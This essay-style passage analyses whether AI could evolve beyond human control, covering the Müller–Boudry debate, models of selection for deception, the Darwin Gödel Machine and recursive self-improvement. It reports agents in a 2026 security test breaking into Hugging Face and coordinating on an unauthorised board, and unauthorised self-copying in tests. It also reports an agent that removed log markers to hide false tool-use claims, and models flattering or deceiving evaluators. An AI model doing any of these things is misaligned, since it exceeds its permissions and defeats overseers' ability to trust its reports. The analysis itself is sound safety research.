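Müller and colleagues doubt that breeding will keep AI under control. Farmers bred cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helps a cow or a maize plant escape. AI developers select for intelligence, which might help an AI escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of the paper from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that an evolving AI need not be cleverer than people to harm them. The rabies virus has no intelligence but can change the behaviour of the mammals it infects. A program that copied itself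 efficiently would also compete with people for electricity and computers.

AI could evolve faster than living things because it can inherit what it learns and improve itself by design. It might also acquire abilities from other lineages. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and colleagues suggest that a language model could work out which abilities it needs to survive and reproduce, then find code that provides them. Bacteria also acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from other species, but they cannot search for the genes they need.

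Antibiotics also illustrate their most important argument, that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for ways around it. Suppose a million programs are loose on the internet and each becomes three every week. Security software then removes 90% of the ordinary programs each week, so their number falls by 70%, but it removes only 50% of a resistant variant, whose number grows by 50%. If one program is resistant at the start, only about 64 programs will remain after ten weeks, but about 58 of them will be resistant.

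Müller and colleagues conclude that human control over AI reproduction must be absolute and complete. The example suggests that less control could be enough. If the software also removed 70% of the resistant programs, each would leave only 0.9 successors on average, and the variant would die out too. Vaccination eradicated smallpox without reaching everybody, because each infected person eventually passed the virus to fewer than one other person on average. But smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated, and the virus couldn't redesign itself.

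### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry replied in May in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) and at greater length on his own site in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* PNAS published a condensed version in July. In the longer essay, he agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but denies that AI is close to it. Müller and colleagues had cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents have offspring, so the process is still breeding.

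He also doubts that intelligence makes a system harder to control. Chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster and are still just as easy to control. He is right about chess programs, but they have no information about the people running them or the world outside the game, so they are a poor guide to agents that can write software and send emails.

The paper had also argued that control is already slipping where anyone can download and modify a model. Some users select for engagement or for evading filters, even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry compares these users to medieval farmers, who bred crops in thousands of separate places without a central plan. He adds that when a company makes an addictive AI, the harm comes from human motives, as with cigarettes. The source of the harm matters for policy, because governments can regulate a tobacco company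 but not blind selection. It matters less for predicting what AI will be like, since a system can be addictive without anyone intending it.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeders of AI can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and may therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a model fails disastrously once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no such failure. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will fail about a hundred times daily. Darwin similarly wrote that man can select only "external and visible characters", whereas nature acts on the whole machinery of life.

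In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that judging AI systems by their behaviour is risky but says that all breeders judged animals this way until recently. Unlike dogs, however, AI systems gain new abilities every few months and work for millions of customers at once.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives AI systems leverage over people, which they could use to gain the ability to replicate. Boudry thinks language models only appear deceptive, because they continue the kinds of stories in their training data. A moth with false eyes on its wings deceives birds in a biological sense, since its genes spread when the trick works. A language model in use, he says, gains no such advantage from deceiving anyone. But a model can gain one during development. If testers reward a misleading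 answer because they believe it, training makes similar answers more likely, and the company may release the version that gives them.

Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not justify delaying action against serious harm. They argue that when society could collapse, the only acceptable policy is to prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible. Boudry replies that excessive caution can also do harm, and cites opposition to nuclear power and to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how near the danger is, and neither offers a way to measure that.

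### A new major transition?

Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith developed the idea of major evolutionary transitions in a 1995 book. In several of these transitions, things that had reproduced separately became parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, microbes merged to form complex cells, and single cells gave rise to animals and plants. Other transitions, such as the emergence of language, changed how information passes between generations. Müller and colleagues warn that evolvable AI could bring another major transition, in which AI replaces or at least dominates humans.

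In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the biologist Paul Rainey distinguishes evolutionary transitions that only change how information is stored and transmitted from those that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. A transition of the second kind would require humans and AI to combine into something that natural selection could act on as a whole. If AI displaced people, the result might be a catastrophe, but it would not be this kind of transition, just as rats do not form a new individual with the island birds they wipe out.

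Our cells show how demanding this is. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy and descend from a microbe, pass from mother to child in the egg, so they can prosper only if the family does. Humans and AI have no such arrangement. One model serves millions of people, and a customer can switch to another in an afternoon. Even if half of all children kept their parents' AI assistant, only about 3% of family lines would still have the original after five generations, so natural selection could do little to favour families whose assistant suited them well.

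*Cognition spaces* (2026) raises the possibility that pairs of humans and AI systems could become units of selection over long periods, under pressures that people find increasingly hard to understand. Cultural selection would produce such units faster than biological inheritance. If companies that combined people and AI in a particular way grew, and others copied the whole arrangement, it could spread as a unit. But it would be a unit only in the loose sense that a business method is, since its people could leave and competitors could use its models.

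### What the agents of 2026 did

In the PNAS exchange, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes a way to measure how close a system is to evolving. Regulators would assess whether the system can become a lineage, as well as how capable it is. The paper lists five properties to assess: whether the system can start new copies, whether changes to it persist, how variants arise, what selects among them, and which outside systems it can reach. Developers would keep records of descent for prompts, memories and tools as well as for models. They would also have to meet fixed conditions before release, such as preventing agents from renting computers on their own and proving that every version can be revoked.

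Rana and Singh call these conditions thresholds, but each is a rule that a developer either follows or breaks rather than a point on a scale. One obvious quantity to measure is the average number of unsupervised copies each copy produces, because a population dies out if this stays below one. Another is how much of any change survives copying, because even a growing population would not evolve without inheritance.

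A case from July 2026 shows why the distinction is useful. OpenAI agents taking part in a computer-security test broke into Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

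One reader of Boudry's later essay cited the incident as evidence of functional self-preservation and replication, and said that the boundary between domesticated and feral had collapsed. The table uses Rana and Singh's five properties to compare the incident with an ordinary computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine.

| Property | OpenAI's agents | Typical computer worm |
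|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised copying | Not established for the models | Yes |
| Changes that persist | Messages, at least during the test | Changes to the code, if any occur |
| Source of variation | Different tactics and messages | Mostly new versions by programmers |
| Selection among variants | Not established | Yes, where versions compete |
| Access to outside systems | Yes | Yes |

The agents clearly had access that nobody had given them, and they acted together, but this does not make them a Darwinian population. Recruiting 700 agents that were already running spread the behavior without producing new agents, so it was not reproduction. To show selection, investigators would have to find that agents with some heritable difference left more successors because of it. OpenAI, not the agents, decided which models to keep and train further.

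The agents' messages are a better candidate for evolution than the agents themselves. An agent could read another's tactic, alter it and post the result, which would be horizontal transmission with guided variation. Investigators could check for this by tracing copied messages, as Adamic and colleagues did on Facebook. The process could run for thousands of messages in a few days, but it would end with the test unless later agents could still read the messages or developers used them as training data.

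Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without authorisation in tests, but say that this ability is "not yet a consequence of evolution". They are right that self-copying removes one obstacle to an ecosystem scenario. To evolve, the copies would still have to survive outside the test and meet Lewontin's conditions there.

### Computer worms as a precedent

Self-copying software has spread for decades and offers some evidence of what happens when programs reproduce without permission. In 1988 a student named Robert Morris released a worm that slowed or disabled thousands of machines. It spread faster than he had intended because he had programmed it to copy itself one time in seven even onto a computer that already seemed to have a copy. In 2003 another worm, Slammer, infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes.

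Neither worm evolved into something more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich classify most computer viruses as marginal Darwinian cases because, although they reproduce at different rates, they have no source of new variation. *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter account of their paper, adds that an intelligent designer often made them. Some viruses do rewrite parts of their own code to avoid detection, but programmers usually designed these changes to alter the code's appearance without changing what it can do. New abilities have come mainly from programmers, as Dawkins found when his own disc became infected.

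Boudry considers viruses the closest analogue to feral AI and finds their history reassuring because attackers gain an advantage, defenders catch up, and neither side wins permanently. He expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt down feral ones, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

A parasite that needs its host usually loses by wiping it out, but this protects the host only while the parasite depends on it. A fungus that infects many species of amphibian has probably driven dozens of them extinct, because it can survive in others. Boudry mentions that human hunters exterminated many large mammals, though he thinks feral AI would face more capable opponents. AI systems currently depend on people to run power stations, make chips and repair data centres, which gives people a great deal of control. If machines took over that work, the comparison with parasites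 would no longer be reassuring.

A language model could also propose changes to a program that are far more likely to work than random ones, which worms have had no way to do. But its size is an obstacle. Slammer was 376 bytes long, while a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, roughly 370 million times as much. Copying the model over a fast connection of one gigabit per second would take about 19 minutes, and running it at a useful speed requires expensive processors whose owners are likely to notice the load. Smaller models need far less time and hardware, so this obstacle will shrink if developers keep making small models more capable.

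## Evolution when AI systems design their successors

A computer worm rarely gains a new ability unless a programmer adds one, but some AI systems can now propose changes to programs like themselves. If they came to design their own successors, people would no longer supply most of the variation. In 2023, after Hendrycks warned that selection would favour selfish AI, the economist Tyler Cowen asked in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* why nobody had put the argument into a mathematical model. He argued that such a model should include people's tendency to copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. It should also include their ability to treat an AI like an employee, with a contract that rewards good work, and to stop investing in it if it shirks.

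Three years later Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, published a model that includes the first of these.

### A tree of possible programs

The standard biological model starts with a list of types. Each type has a fitness, and its offspring have some probability of mutating into each of the other types. Mutations in DNA are mostly small and roughly reversible, so the population settles into a stable mix of types.

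The fittest type doesn't always dominate that mix. Suppose one type leaves three offspring on average, but half carry a mutation that stops them from reproducing. Another type leaves only two, but 90% of them can reproduce. The first line multiplies by 1.5 each generation and the second by 1.8, so the second eventually outnumbers the first. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because the successful type sits on a low, broad hill in the fitness landscape, where most mutations do little harm. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect.

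The assumptions behind the stable mix fail when AI systems design their successors. An AI might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it, and later generations would be very unlikely to return to the old design by chance. The number of programs that would fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. Nearly all of these programs would crash or run forever without doing anything, but even a minute fraction of them could still include a great many AI systems that can design others.

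Harris therefore replaces the list with a tree that never ends. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design. A generation has three steps:

1. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants will get. This amount is the program's fitness, *f*.
2. Each program proposes successors. The probability that program *m* proposes program *n* is *Q*ₙₘ.
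3. The successors take over from the programs that designed them.

If *y*ₘ is the amount of program *m* in one generation, the amount of its successor *n* in the next is

*y*ₙ = *Q*ₙₘ *f*ₘ *y*ₘ.

For example, 100 copies of a program with fitness 2 will have 200 successors, and a design that the program proposes 30% of the time will make up 60 of them. People control *f*, since they own the computers and can refuse to run a successor, but they can't choose what a program proposes, because *Q* depends entirely on how the program works.

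### Success over many generations

A program's own fitness can be a poor guide to how well its line will do. Suppose that program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B and all its descendants have fitness 2. If people start with one copy of each, the two lines grow as follows:

| Generations | Size of A's line | Size of B's line | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
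| 1 | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 73% |
| 10 | 3 | 1,024 | 99.7% |

Harris measures long-term success by the lineage exponent. If *Z*ₙ(*s*) is the size of program *n*'s line after *s* generations, its lineage exponent is

*g*ₙ = lim *Z*ₙ(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* → ∞,

which is the factor by which the line multiplies in a typical generation over the long run. B's exponent is 2. For A, the formula gives 1.73 after two generations and 1.12 after ten, and it approaches 1, because A's line tripled once and never grew again.

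A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, since the descendant's line is part of the ancestor's. It can be lower, and the lines in which it has fallen eventually shrink to a negligible share of the population. Selection therefore favours programs that are good at designing successors whose own successors will also do well. The people allocating the computing power can't observe this ability directly. After one generation, they would see that A had done better than B, but the designs that will reverse that result might not exist yet.

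### When fitness rises and when it doesn't

Fisher's theorem doesn't apply here, because every generation can bring large mutations. Average fitness can even fall towards zero if each program can design only one successor and each successor is slightly worse than its parent, because people then have nothing better to run.

Harris proves that fitness will approach its maximum under two conditions. The fitness of the original program's descendants must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance, *η*, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the program that produced it and produces only more locked copies.

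Suppose the maximum fitness is 2 and *η* is 10%. At least a tenth of the successors of every unlocked program are locked copies, so the unlocked population can multiply by at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 in each generation. Once some program reaches a fitness of 1.95, its locked copies multiply by 1.95. If the two groups start out equal, the locked copies will outnumber the unlocked programs by about 3,000 to one after 100 generations. The same argument works for any level below 2, so average fitness approaches 2.

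Locked copies are easy to make in software, since a company can keep an old weights file and continue running it. Guaranteeing that their fitness stays the same is harder, because fitness also depends on rival models. The theorem also sets no time limit for reaching the maximum. That maximum is the best that this program's descendants could reach, which may be far below what a different starting program could have led to.

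High fitness doesn't guarantee that the programs are good for people, either. If each ordinary program does one unit of good, but one program in a million does 10 million units of harm, the average effect is about nine units of harm per program. Harris shows that if there is a limit to how much harm a program can do, expected usefulness settles at the level that goes with maximum fitness. Without that limit, a tiny and shrinking minority of programs could still cause a catastrophe.

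### Selection for deception

In another version of the model, a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real ability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it. Programs inherit ability and deception separately, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design an able successor. If the two conditions for rising fitness hold, ability and deception both approach their maximum.

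For example, suppose that ability can contribute up to 10 to fitness and deception up to 2. The most able honest programs have a fitness of 10, and equally able deceptive ones have 12. If the two kinds start equally common, after 25 generations there will be about one honest program for every hundred deceptive ones. Cowen expected AI systems to evolve to please people, at least for a while, and this result shows why that might not be reassuring.

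As with the lawbreaking agents, the result depends on how often people catch the deceivers and stop running them.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by automatic tests, such as scores on a well-defined task, instead of by human judgement. Programs would then have no human evaluator to deceive, although they could still exploit flaws in the tests. He offers this as a provisional conclusion from a very simple model, in which programs don't communicate, form alliances, react to what people do, or change how they design successors in response to their rivals.

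A tree also cannot represent merging or borrowing. In the AI industry, A's developers could copy B's methods after a generation or two, and B's line might never take over. The model probably fits competition between companies less well than it fits a closed system, in which every program descends from one ancestor and borrows nothing from outside.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a closed system of roughly this kind in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). They named it partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

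Each individual in its population is a coding agent, a program that gives a language model a task and the tools to do it. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent looks at the record of its attempts at the test problems, proposes an improvement, and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

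After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, up from 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score on the full test rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. Some of these changes also helped with a different language model. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%.

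They also tested which parts of the process mattered. When the original agent made all the changes, instead of each parent modifying its own code, scores rose at first but soon levelled off. Without the archive, the system always modified the latest agent, so one bad change made later improvements harder. With the archive, the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored worse than their parents. A rule that kept only immediate improvements would have ended that line, much as choosing A after one generation would have ended B's line.

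The archive works much like locked copies, because a good agent stays available however badly its descendants turn out. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, comes closer to selecting whole lineages. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), it chooses the next agent by the performance of a parent and all its descendants, a similar idea to the lineage exponent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to Huxley's concept of a clade, an ancestor and all its descendants.

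The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine redesigned only a small part of themselves. The language model's weights never changed, so the agents learned to use a fixed model better. The researchers also wrote the rule for choosing parents, and the agents couldn't alter it. Newer systems relax some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes one called Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making changes can also be changed. Scores have risen too. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites reported scores of 56.7% and 78.3% for two later projects on 60 SWE-bench problems. But these projects used different language models, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from better self-improvement.

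### Fast adaptation to the wrong target

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines how much faster a population adapts when its members can direct their own improvement. In the paper's model, each individual chooses between two actions. Only one action succeeds in each generation, the same one for everybody, and individuals who chose the other leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability *p*, the population grows fastest when a share *p* of its members choose it. If every member always chose the likelier action, the population would die out the first time that action failed.

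If a share *f* choose the first action instead, the population loses growth in each generation equal to

*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

With *p* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.4, this is 0.081, or about 8% less growth per generation. Lo and Zhao start with a population suited to *p* = 0.4, change *p* to 0.6, and measure how long the population takes to recover. At the start, only one individual in 10,000 behaves in the way that is best for *p* = 0.6.

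| How the population adapts | Generations to recover 90% of the lost growth | Generations to recover 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian: selection alone | 125 | 145 |
| Lamarckian: each generation also closes 10% of the gap by learning | 11 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, trying one variant per generation | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, trying ten variants per generation | 2.0 | 3.9 |

Under selection alone, the well-adapted line starts out very rare, and most of the time passes before it becomes common. Under the Lamarckian rule, which is the same as Boyd and Richerson's guided variation, adaptation doesn't have to wait for that line to spread. In the agent-directed version, individuals also generate variants of their behaviour, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap to the optimum, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, and learning then improves it further.

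Learning doesn't always beat selection. If each generation closes only 1% of the gap, the Lamarckian population needs 223 generations to recover 99% of the lost growth, while selection alone needs 145. The advantage of agent-directed search also depends largely on assuming that every variant moves in the right direction. In real AI research most changes fail, so the model shows how much foresight would help a system that had it, but not that AI systems have it.

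The model is more informative about what happens when the evaluator is wrong. Suppose the evaluator rewards behaviour close to 0.7, although 0.6 is best. The agents approach 0.7 just as quickly as they would have approached 0.6, and their measured performance keeps improving. But their real loss of growth stops falling at about 28% of its original level, and trying more variants only gets them to 0.7 sooner.

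Selection by real results eventually corrects the mistake, because the line that behaves correctly grows faster. By a rough calculation, that line would need about 400 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. If the evaluator's target were 0.61, the error would do far less harm but last roughly 44,000 generations. The correction is possible only because somebody kept the right behaviour from the start.

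These results apply to any evaluator with the wrong target, human or automatic, so they are also relevant to Harris's advice to use objective tests. Lo and Zhao describe a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine in which researchers wanted agents to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. An automatic test looked for markers in the agents' logs to detect these claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the test rewarded it for hiding the fault even though the score involved no human judgement.

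Objective tests would have helped with GPT-4o's flattery, but, as with AlphaEvolve, they work well only where a computer can measure what people want. Lo and Zhao also recommend independent evaluation. This is sensible because a system gains no reproductive advantage by passing a test that doesn't affect how much computing power its descendants get. But once developers discard systems that fail the independent test, passing it becomes part of fitness, and selection will favour systems that exploit its flaws too.

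### How far the loop has closed

AI systems now do a large part of the work of making new ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work, so the figure depends partly on Claude models' ratings of Claude's work.

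The share of research work that Claude leads, 26%, doesn't directly measure how much faster the research gets done. If it were a share of working time, and Claude finished its part instantly while people did the rest at their old speed, the research would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 35%. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude mostly leads tasks that weren't delaying other work.

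Whether this help can keep progress accelerating is a separate question, which Tom Cunningham of METR and his colleagues study in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI progress would speed up even if companies stopped adding staff and computers. Their condition uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if

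*a* + *bc* > 1,

where *a* is the direct effect of better training methods on the rate at which researchers find further ones, *b* is the effect of better methods on AI capabilities, and *c* is the effect of those capabilities on the rate of discovery.

If *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.6, the total is 0.7, so progress continues but its growth rate falls as the remaining improvements get harder to find. If AI became more useful to researchers and *c* rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and growth would speed up. The total plays the same role as *φ* in the equation for Kurzweil's argument.

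Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to real data using Epoch's Capabilities Index. They estimate that each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. Their rough figure for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%. At 9% per point, productivity would still grow 2.4-fold over ten points, compared with fourfold at 15%, so AI can help researchers a great deal without passing the threshold. The 9% figure relies partly on engineers' reports of their own speed. Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising and don't rule out that it will pass 15% soon.

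This doesn't contradict METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Anthropic is also buying more computers and hiring more people, and revenue from better models helps pay for both. Progress can accelerate this way for years, but it would slow again if the money ran out before the feedback became strong enough.

The feedback could also strengthen for a while and then weaken. Suppose that two steps of training cost the same and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls to 55%, but even if that step became free, the total could not fall below 50% unless the other step also improved. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, because AI is likely to help most with work that a computer can check quickly. Experiments may be another bottleneck, because an AI that has ideas faster still needs computers to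 test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Harris's model assumes that a program determines the probabilities of all its possible successors. At present, people and AI systems determine them together, and people can still change an AI's proposed design before training begins. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how quickly that is changing. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power AI companies spend on running models to do research, one of the figures they would need to estimate the strength of the feedback properly.
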